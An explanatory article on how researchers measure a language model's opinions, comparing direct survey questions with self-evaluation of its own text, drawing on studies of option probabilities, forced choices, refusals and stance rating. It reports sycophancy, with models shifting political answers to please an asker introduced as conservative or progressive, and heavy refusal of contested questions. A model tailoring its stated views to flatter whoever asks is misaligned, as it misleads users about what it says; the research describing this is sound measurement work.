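# Inferring a language model's opinions from its judgements of its own text, compared with asking it directly

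## What a language model's opinion can mean

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to the public as chatbots and writing assistants. People put political and moral questions to these models and ask them to draft essays on disputed subjects, so researchers have tried to establish whether a given model leans to one side of a controversy. The obvious method is the direct question, which asks the model to state its view, often by choosing one of the fixed answers to a survey item. Other researchers use indirect elicitation, inferring a view from something else the model does. In self-evaluation, one form of indirect elicitation, the model writes about a subject and then judges what it wrote, usually in a new conversation.

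Direct and indirect methods can give different results for the same model on the same issue. Judging which result is right requires first knowing what an "opinion" would be in a language model, and that depends on how the model produces its answers.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model is, strictly speaking, a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A chatbot is a larger system built around that function. Its software feeds in the conversation so far, draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

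Suppose a user asks whether a wealth tax, an annual levy on what rich people own, is a good idea. If the function gives "There" a probability of 0.5 and "Yes" a probability of 0.3, about half of all replies will open with something like "There are arguments on both sides" and about three in ten with a plain yes. The opening affects the rest of the reply because every later probability depends on the tokens already written, so a reply that begins with "Yes" will usually go on to defend a yes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of one, the software picks each token with the probability the function gives it. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

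The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the function until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text that includes arguments both for and against wealth taxes. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises Meta's recipe for its Llama 3.1 models, which combined training on example replies with two methods that steer the model towards replies people prefer.

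Developers also use post-training to teach a model to decline contested questions or balance its answers. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and its rulebook for model behaviour, the Model Spec, has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Anthropic trains and tests its Claude models for political even-handedness. It also trains them on a long document about Claude's intended values, which it calls a constitution, and has Claude use that document to write further training material. The company concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

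Such training shows in the replies. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of an online political quiz, including the claim that the rich are too highly taxed. They listed the quiz's four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, but did not insist that the model pick one. Four of the ten models never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that failed to pick an answer, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion. Yet 22 of the 100 argued for only one side, so at least 17 must have done both. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, but their replies show why a disclaimer alone cannot establish that a model is neutral.

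Post-training can also change the substance of answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a psychological questionnaire about the nature of the world before and after post-training. The pretrained version scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive, while the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a chatbot's stated views depend partly on the company that made it, as well as on the text it learned from.

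### A stated view, a slant and a preference

Researchers use "opinion" loosely. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) includes opinions under "attitudes" and finds that most of the research concerns politics and public affairs. The example of a wealth tax helps distinguish three things that are called opinions.

When asked whether a wealth tax is good, the model replies that it has no personal views and sets out the considerations on each side, so it has no stated view on the question. A researcher can then tell the model that it must choose an option. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model does not take a side by default, the side it takes when forced to choose is poor evidence about the model.

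In another conversation, a user asks the same model for a newspaper article explaining wealth taxes, and nobody mentions the model's views. The article opens with figures on inequality and gives five paragraphs to the case for the tax and one sentence to the worry that wealthy people will leave the country. This is slant, a property of the text that a reader can identify without assuming the model has an opinion. Its cause may be mundane. Supporters of wealth taxes may have written most of the explanatory articles in the training text, or the training that taught the model to balance its answers to questions may have had little effect on its articles.

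A researcher has a model write one article for a wealth tax and another against it, then shows it both in a fresh conversation and asks which it prefers. The model picks the article in favour. This is a choice between texts that could rest on the policy, the quality of the argument or the prose, so it doesn't amount to saying that a wealth tax is good.

A model can decline to give its opinion of a subject, write warmly about it and prefer the favourable article without contradicting itself, because each behaviour is evidence about a different question. The slant of its writing is most useful to someone who wants to know how the model would affect a newspaper's coverage. Someone checking whether the model follows its developer's rules on neutrality will care more about the view it states when asked.

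### Whether there is an opinion to find

Some researchers doubt that any of this amounts to an opinion. In *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, Pikuliak (2024) objects to giving models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people. He argues that a model's answers to particular survey questions may not generalise to its behaviour elsewhere, and that models are even more susceptible than people to demand characteristics, which are cues that lead a subject to give the answer the situation seems to call for. A single model will also often express contradictory ideologies at once, which nobody would expect of a human respondent.

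One of his examples comes from a test of social bias. The tester compares the probabilities a model gives to "soft" and "determined" in a sentence such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". A model that favours "soft" appears to hold a stereotype about girls. But when Pikuliak and his co-authors swapped "girls" and "boys", the scores of an older model called RoBERTa hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the original and swapped versions. The model barely took account of whom the sentence described and tended to favour the more common word. A wealth-tax survey could go wrong in the same way if the model agrees that a country should adopt the tax and agrees just as readily that it should not.

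Conversation can also shift a model's stated views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's on political issues after it read texts from the opposing position. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and argues that the model has no fixed answer for a researcher to uncover, because the prompt helps produce the answer.

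The usual reply is that a repeatable tendency matters whether or not it is called an opinion. If nine in ten of a model's articles on wealth taxes favour them, readers will encounter that slant even if the model believes nothing. Some philosophers would count such tendencies as beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that believing something consists in having suitable dispositions across a range of circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a related account, in which a system's beliefs are the views of the world that would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals.

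Researchers can describe a language model as having beliefs without settling whether it really has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" for whatever helps to explain and predict what a model does. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits his definition is a stipulation. The term is convenient for researchers, but using it does not create the stability that Pikuliak finds missing.

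Evidence might. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a yes-or-no decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt *j*, they took the chance of a yes to follow

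logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The two constants describe the prompt: together they fix how strong the belief must be before a yes becomes likelier than a no, and β*ⱼ*, which is always positive, fixes how sharply the answer changes around that point. If a model's answers had no common source, no value of *z* would fit them.

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single direct request for a probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, which favours asking directly. But whether a patient has kidney disease is a question of fact, and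 training for political balance has no obvious bearing on it, so we can't assume that a model's answers about a wealth tax are equally coherent. If a lean inferred from some of those answers predicted the rest, as in this experiment, that would be evidence that they are.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion, though its results are more mixed. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers instilled beliefs in models and then changed the instructions under which the models answered. The models still chose the trained belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. Models that had learned to see themselves as worthless expressed their own needs less often than models that had learned to see themselves as worthy. However, conformity did not change, and another measure moved in the opposite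 direction to the one predicted. A model can evidently have a lasting tendency that affects more than its questionnaire answers, though the researchers had instilled these tendencies deliberately.

Röttger and colleagues take a position between the two camps. On some propositions their models gave the same answer however the prompt was worded, while on others the answer varied, as if each wording drew afresh from a range of opinions. If that is right, researchers have to settle the dispute issue by issue rather than for a whole model. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend local claims. For example, a researcher can check whether a model's newspaper articles favour a wealth tax, but calling the model left-wing makes a claim about many situations that nobody has tested.

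It is also unclear what the opinion would belong to. Shanahan thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of the bare function, which does nothing until it is part of a larger system. Chalmers ties his quasi-beliefs to a single thread of conversation. Smolin and Wilder found some support for looking at single conversations. They had two models reason about a case several times, and roughly half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A statement about the model's opinion of the wealth tax therefore needs many conversations, because each one is only a sample.

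### Reliability, consistency and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when a researcher repeats the procedure. A researcher can test this by requesting the wealth-tax article 50 times, then another 50, and comparing the share of favourable articles in the two batches. Models' answers are often reliable. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their world-belief questionnaire to each of eight models ten times and found little variation within a model. High reliability can be easy to achieve, though, because setting the temperature to zero nearly guarantees it.

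*Consistency* is how far answers agree when the wording, format or task changes but the issue stays the same. One can test it by asking whether the country should adopt a wealth tax, then whether it should reject one, and checking whether the two answers are compatible. Röttger and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same answer. But when they rephrased the question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Answer length also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models favour in short and long replies, and finds that the match depends heavily on how many arguments the long reply contains.

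*Construct validity* is how far a procedure measures what it is said to measure. If a model rates its own wealth-tax article as favourable, people can read the article to check that the rating follows its stance on the tax rather than, say, its cheerful tone. Repeating the rating can't replace this check, because consistent scores can still disagree with other evidence. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model scored stakeholders' texts about the risks of AI five times. The scores were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.994 (1 is perfect agreement), but they differed from what the same stakeholders had reported in a standardised survey. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) catalogues several ways to gather evidence of construct validity. Face validity requires only a quick look at whether the results seem reasonable. Convergent validity, which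 is agreement with another measure of the same thing, is harder to establish but provides stronger evidence.

*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the original study. A researcher can test it here by checking whether a lean found in English newspaper articles on the wealth tax also appears in French ones, or in the next version of the model.

*Ecological validity* is the part of external validity that concerns real use. It has two parts that are easily confused. One is resemblance, which the researcher's wealth-tax prompts have if a reader cannot tell them apart from the messages users actually send about the tax. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), survey items fail this test badly because they do not represent how people use chatbots. OpenAI built its political bias evaluation, about 500 prompts on 100 topics, to mirror real-world usage.

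The other half is testing whether the scores predict behaviour, for example whether the models that score as most favourable to a wealth tax also give ordinary users the most favourable accounts of it. An artificial question may pass this test, and a realistic prompt may fail it if the answer depends on a detail of the prompt's wording. Pikuliak describes a case in which quiz scores failed. Feng and colleagues trained models on politically slanted text, scored them on the same online quiz that Röttger and colleagues used, and then tested them on detecting hate speech and misinformation. The quiz placed the model trained on left-leaning news and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts in its authoritarian-left quarter, but the two were at opposite extremes in the detection tasks.

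## Asking the model directly

A researcher can ask a model for its view of a wealth tax in four ways: list some answers and measure the probability the model gives each one, make the model pick an answer from the list, ask for a number on a scale, or let it reply in its own words. Each method requires decisions unrelated to taxation, such as how to count a refusal, and some of those decisions can change the result from agreement to disagreement.

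### Option probabilities

Pollsters have already written careful questions about contested issues and recorded how people answer them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The models are long out of date, but later studies still use the question set, named OpinionQA, and its scoring method.

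Instead of collecting replies, they looked at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The prompt sets out the question with lettered options, so that token ought to be a letter. Suppose a poll asks how much a wealth tax would help the country, with these invented results:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Model's opinion distribution | People polled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A great deal | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
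| B. A fair amount | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C. Not much | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D. Not at all | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| E. Refused | 0.15 | left out | left out |
| Any other token | 0.25 | left out | – |

The companies' software returns the logarithm of each probability, lp. To get the opinion distribution *D*, one undoes the logarithm and divides by the total for the options other than refusal:

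*D*(A) = exp(lp(A)) / [exp(lp(A)) + exp(lp(B)) + exp(lp(C)) + exp(lp(D))].

Here the probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.60, so A's share is 0.36/0.60 = 0.60. Refusal's share is calculated separately, over all five letters, and is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

The next step compares the model with the people polled. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1 to 4 and use the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it travels. In the example the model has 0.30 too much on A. Moving 0.10 of that to B, 0.10 to C and 0.10 to D reproduces the public's answers, at a cost of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. The similarity between two sets of answers to a list of questions *Q* is then

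similarity = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ [1 − *W*(*q*)/(*N* − 1)],

where the sum runs over the questions, *W*(*q*) is the distance on question *q* and *N* is its number of options, leaving out refusal. With four options the distance can't exceed 3, so the similarity here is 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80. A score of 1 means identical distributions.

This measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in the country answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" should count as closer than one that answered "not at all", but several standard measures would score the two models the same.

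A low similarity score can reflect how concentrated a model's answers are as well as which side they take. text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI trained on human feedback, scored 0.721 with people who call themselves liberal and 0.683 with conservatives, which looks like a liberal lean. But ada, a small OpenAI model without that training, scored higher with both groups, at 0.798 with liberals and 0.810 with conservatives. This is probably because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while the members of any group disagree among themselves, so its answers didn't match any group's especially well.

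### The first token and the written answer

In the table, a quarter of the probability goes to tokens that aren't option letters. Santurkar and colleagues ignored the probability on such tokens after checking that the options received at least 30% on average. Ignoring it is risky with a chat model, because the reply may well open with "Sure" or a disclaimer. The letter probabilities then describe a reply the model seldom gives.

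In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 of the OpinionQA questions and compared the letter most probable as the first token with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, since the first-token method records a letter even when the written reply declines to choose, but many mismatches did not involve refusal.

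Telling the model to start with a letter narrowed the gap in five of the six models. Showing it a sample answer worked less well. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to begin with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. They also changed less when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, in five of the six models.

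To learn what users will read, researchers should therefore score the written answer, as the 2025 and 2026 studies described below do. The drawback is that estimating the whole distribution of answers this way takes many replies.

### Forced choices and refusals

Röttger and colleagues gave language models an online quiz, the Political Compass Test, and used increasingly forceful prompts when the models would not pick an option. The mildest prompt told the model to answer only with the label of an option. The strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models then chose an option at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped once the prompt mentioned harm. If a researcher compares several models using one forceful prompt, some of the difference between their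 results comes from how they respond to pressure.

Most of the remaining replies have content and shouldn't be treated as missing data. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies without a valid choice. Only six were outright refusals, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. The test has no neutral option, so a model can't register a balanced position.

A model's measured refusal rate also depends on the method. Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters and found that text-davinci-003 refused about 2% of the time, close to the 1.5% rate among the people polled. Wang and colleagues read written replies to questions from the same collection and found that the smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the time. The models differ, so the method explains only some of the gap.

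How refusals are counted can change a result, as a more recent case shows. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) took 107 disputed issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica debate website that gives a "pro" and a "con" side for each. Its prompts demanded an answer of A or B, in six wordings run 15 times each, for 90 replies per issue. On gun control, Claude Opus 4 refused in 75 replies (83.3%), took the "pro" side in 13 (14.4%) and the "con" side in 2. Its "pro" share of all replies was the lowest of the five models tested on every issue, which makes it look like the least supportive model. But nearly nine in ten of its replies that took a side supported gun control.

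Both figures are correct, but a study that publishes only one of them will mislead readers. Opus 4 also stopped refusing when Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments about the issue to the prompt, even when they included an equal number for each side. A person who pastes in two newspaper columns before asking might therefore get a stance that the question alone would not have produced.

### Numbers on a scale

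A numerical scale leaves room for a lukewarm answer, but the result then depends on how the software selects the number. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small open models on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's values and beliefs. Most human answers to the survey are scores on a scale of up to ten points. Libovický asked the models for either the number alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by the number. He also compared greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, with the random sampling that chatbots usually use.

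Libovický measured the distance between a model and a country as the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the country's average answers, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, while Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair among his six countries, are 0.069 apart. A model from the French company Mistral was 0.022 from the Americans when it reasoned first and its answers were sampled. With greedy decoding, the same questions and the same request for reasoning, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germans and Iranians.

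Greedy decoding can do this because the most probable reply may not be typical. If three in ten replies would give a score of 8 and the other seven would be spread between 2 and 6, greedy decoding could return 8 every time. Across the four models and two kinds of prompt, sampling brought the answers closer to the American average in all eight comparisons. It also brought them closer in seven of the eight when measured by KL divergence, which compares the whole spread of answers. Reasoning first was less reliable, since with sampling it helped three models but roughly doubled the distance for the fourth, EuroLLM.

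These models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and the effects may differ in size in larger models. Even so, a published distance between a larger model and a population is probably also hard to interpret without the decoding settings. Libovický found that a stable estimate took about 100 samples, but most of the earlier studies he lists drew between one and ten.

Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated in the way people's are. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society may, for instance, be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He computed the correlation between every pair of questions, for people and for repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. The distance between any two of the countries he studied is between 0.64 and 0.95. The Mistral setup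 that closely matched the American averages was 1.62 away from the American pattern. Its answers were tied to one another much more rigidly than people's are.

### Free answers

A model that answers freely can hedge or take both sides. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to give their views on each Political Compass proposition in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. They still asked for a clear stance so that they could compare the results with the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or doing neither, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly on a sample of 200.

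On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose an answer from a list and mostly disagreed when it wrote its own. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. Most of the changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian end on social ones, so a researcher who switched formats would also have reported a different political position.

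It is hard to say which answer is closer to the truth. Free answers were somewhat more consistent across ten wordings, with GPT-3.5 contradicting itself on 13 propositions, compared with 23 when it chose from a list. But Röttger and colleagues point out that a general tendency to disagree in essays would produce the same consistency. They prefer free answers mainly because these are closer to real use. That is a good reason if the concern is what users will encounter, but it doesn't show that free answers reflect the model's views more accurately.

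### A lean towards "pro"

Every change ran from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that models agree too readily with a proposition in a list. Survey researchers call this tendency in people acquiescence. Triedman and Shmatikov's results may be another example. All five models that they ran on every issue gave more "pro" than "con" answers on most issues, from 57.7% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The issues range from police body cameras to whether golf is a sport. No political outlook obviously connects them, so the question format is a plausible cause.

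The prompts partly support this suspicion. The six wordings form three pairs, and the second wording in each pair reverses the order of the two positions, so any bias toward the first position or the letter A should cancel out. As printed in the paper's appendix, however, A means "pro" in both wordings of one pair. A model that always chose A would therefore answer "pro" two-thirds of the time on every issue.

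The scoring may also contain an error. On several issues the shares are exactly 83.3% and 16.7%, or five-sixths and one-sixth. This would happen if a model always took the same side, but one wording in six either flipped its answer or was mislabelled. Such an error is only an inference from the published figures, and it would make a lean look weaker rather than create one.

The subject matter could explain the lean just as well. ProCon frames each debate as a question, and "pro" means answering yes, which may be the more attractive side of most of its debates. The models could also answer no, since all five opposed book bans and bans on pit bulls. A fair test would reword every issue so that yes meant the opposite, such as by asking whether schools should keep disputed books instead of whether they should ban them. If the models still leaned toward yes, the format would be the cause. Triedman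 and Shmatikov did not run that test, so a format effect remains a plausible guess.

Acquiescence can't explain the Political Compass results in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), where all six recent models tested scored to the left. By their count, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the propositions and the left-wing answer to only 20, so a model that agreed with everything would score to the right.

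### Who the model is told is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested how much of that left-wing score depends on who is asking. They collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a short Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and about 1,500 Pew survey questions of the kind in OpinionQA. For the survey questions, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether each answer was closer to Democrats' answers or Republicans'.

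On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Törnberg and Schimmel then placed one sentence before the question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14 and 43%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from left to right, and GPT-4o stayed on the left. When the sentence described the asker as a progressive Democrat instead, the share closer to Democrats rose by only 10 to 17 points, to between 85 and 93%.

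The conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. This is partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions in four has little room to move further in that direction. Törnberg and Schimmel think a model also treats a bare survey question as coming from someone who would welcome a left-leaning answer, so the usual score already contains some sycophancy. They asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the unnamed asker, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

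The shift is hard to dispute, since it appeared in all six models and hardly changed when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the experiment. Their explanation of the usual score, that the models imagine an academic is asking, is less secure. In a smaller test on the 30 most divisive questions, they introduced the asker as an ordinary American or as a retiree filling in a survey received by post. The distance from Democrats grew by only about 0.03, whereas introducing a conservative Republican increased it by 0.47. If the models had been imagining an academic, the retiree should have made more of a difference. The models also placed the unnamed asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

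Another possibility is that a model treats the opening words as an instruction to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but doubt that it explains all of it. Whatever the cause, a score from a single prompt describes how the model answers one kind of asker. A newspaper that uses such a score to report that a model supports a wealth tax doesn't know what the model tells a reader who has just said he is a Republican.

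### What direct questions do well

Direct questions take little compute because the reply can be a single letter, so researchers can ask enough of them to tell a real difference from noise. Törnberg and Schimmel ran 36,000 extra queries to check whether their results would repeat. In most cases the model gave the same letter in all four runs at the normal temperature, so these answers are reliable, even though they change depending on who is asking.

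Direct questioning is also transparent, because anyone can read the question, the options and the answer. With a fixed list of options, nobody has to judge the stance of an essay. Researchers have found faults in the procedure largely because it is so simple that they can change one sentence, one setting or the order of two options and see how the score changes.

The greatest advantage of asking directly is that the model's answers can be compared with people's. On its own, a similarity of 0.80 is hard to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues had human answers to the same questions, so they could report that most of their models resembled the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans resemble each other on climate change. The comparison is inexact, however. The Pew answers date from 2017 to 2021, and public opinion may have changed since. Libovický left out questions about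 income, health and personal experience because models would probably refuse them. For the same reason, he changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life", so the models were answering about humanity in general when people had answered about themselves.

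## Having the model rate what it wrote about a person

A chatbot asked who a politician is may describe her favourably or unfavourably, even though nobody requested an opinion. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) built a test around that question in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They had 19 models describe nearly 4,000 public figures, then used stance rating, a form of self-evaluation in which each model rated the attitude its own descriptions conveyed.

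### The two prompts

The researchers begin with a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," without hinting that anyone will search the reply for opinions. In the full example in Buyl and colleagues' preprint, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded with a short profile of Snowden, the American contractor who leaked documents about government surveillance in 2013. The profile covered his jobs, the leaks, his flight to Hong Kong and Russia and the charges against him. It added that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor.

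The researchers then open a new conversation with the same model, so it has no record of writing the profile. They paste in the text, say that "someone" wrote it, and ask, "What does the person writing this text likely think about Edward Snowden?" The model must answer with one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude chose "neutral".

Buyl and colleagues chose this wording by testing alternatives. The options for each part of the prompts allowed 288 combinations, and they tried 12 of these in each of two rounds, on 200 figures. When they asked for a moral evaluation of the person before the rating, models often refused to go on. Starting afresh and attributing the text to "someone" cut the refusals sharply. In each round they kept the version with the fewest invalid replies, but a prompt that gets more valid replies does not necessarily get more accurate readings of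 the text. They used the winning wording for all the main results, so it is unknown how much those results depend on it.

### From a label to a score

The five labels become the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For example, a user asks in English about Ilse Varnak, an invented finance minister who brought in a wealth tax in the 1990s. The model writes that the tax paid for a national network of nurseries, that critics blamed it for driving investment abroad, and that Varnak "remains a respected voice on inequality". In a new conversation, the model judges that the writer of this text thinks well of her and answers "positive", which gives her a score of 0.75. When a user asks in Chinese, the model leaves out the nurseries and calls the tax controversial. It rates that text "neutral", so Varnak's score in Chinese is 0.5.

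A single score means little, so Buyl and colleagues grouped the figures by ideology. GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assigned tags from a list of 61, which the researchers had adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to code party manifestos. Each tag marks a political position or connection, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. Varnak would probably receive the one for supporting equality. A model's score for a tag is the average over everyone who has it:

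*m*(*r*, *t*) = (1/|*Pₜ*|) · Σ *s*(*r*, *p*),

where *r* is a model answering in a particular language, *Pₜ* is the set of figures with tag *t*, *s*(*r*, *p*) is the score for figure *p*, and the sum runs over the figures in *Pₜ*.

These averages are hard to compare across languages. Ratings in Arabic and Chinese were more positive overall and ratings in Russian the least positive, and Buyl and colleagues could not tell whether "very positive" in Chinese would have been "positive" in English. To compare languages they therefore subtracted each tag's average across languages, then each language's average across the tags. With invented numbers for two languages and two tags, this gives:

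| Figures who support | English | Chinese | English, adjusted | Chinese, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Nationalisation | 0.60 | 0.76 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The model described supporters of equality equally warmly in both languages. After the adjustment it still appears to favour them in English, because it was warmer towards the other group in Chinese. When Buyl and colleagues write that a language "relatively" favours some kind of person, they are describing how warmth is distributed across groups in the model's answers in that language. A reader can't infer that the descriptions were more flattering.

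The tags can also be misleading. GPT-4 tagged Snowden as a supporter of Russia, presumably because his Wikipedia summary mentions his Russian citizenship. A model that admires him as a defender of privacy would then seem a little friendlier to Russia. Buyl and colleagues spot-checked the tags but did not verify them systematically. Because the tags are the same for every model, such errors can't create a difference between two models that give each person the same rating, but they can make a real difference over privacy, for example, look like one over Russia.

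### The figures, the models and the discarded replies

The names come from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people compiled from Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept those who were born after 1850, did not die before 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They included every social activist, political scientist and diplomat who met these criteria, and required a minimum level of popularity for everyone else. Of the final 3,991 people, 2,137 are politicians or military personnel. Another 1,087, including the footballer Romelu Lukaku, come from the occupations that the researchers thought least likely to be controversial. Westerners, especially Americans, are over-represented and Africans are under-represented.

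Six of the models were American, four Chinese, three Russian and two French, with one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers ran them in November and December 2024, using each model only in languages it officially supports. This produced 77 model-language pairs and 307,307 rated descriptions, one for each figure in each pair. Without repeated descriptions, we can't know how often a second request would have changed the label, though averages over many figures are steadier.

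GPT-4o compared every description with the person's Wikipedia summary and rejected it if the two were clearly about different people. Dates and places did not have to match. This step also caught refusals, and it removed 14.26% of the replies. GPT-3.5 then reduced wordy ratings to one of the five labels, failing on 0.36% of the remaining replies. Buyl and colleagues also excluded a person from a language's results if fewer than half the models gave a valid reply, which left 257,417 scores for 3,978 people. They do not report having people rate any of the descriptions.

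Some of the discarded replies avoided questions about political figures. YandexGPT suggested a web search when asked about Hunter Biden, son of the former American president. The Russian model GigaChat changed the subject when asked to rate a text about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. If a developer trains a model to avoid discussing dissidents, this procedure records no score where it might have recorded a low one. The published differences could therefore understate how differently the models treat such people.

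### Differences by language and developer

The paper's first version, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), covered 17 models and 4,339 people in English and Chinese only. It is still useful because some of its comparisons change either the language or the developer and keep the other the same.

| Comparison | What changes | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same models in Chinese and in English (2024) | Language | Warmer towards critics of China in English, and towards Marxists and supporters of economic planning in Chinese |
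| Western and other models, all in English (2024) | Developer's region | Western models warmer towards advocates of human rights, equality and peace; the others towards advocates of nationalisation, centralisation, and law and order |
| Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English (2026) | Both | American models warmer towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists; Chinese models towards Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders |
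| Google's Gemini and other American models, all in English (2026) | Company | Gemini warmer towards people who stand for inclusion, equity and sustainability |

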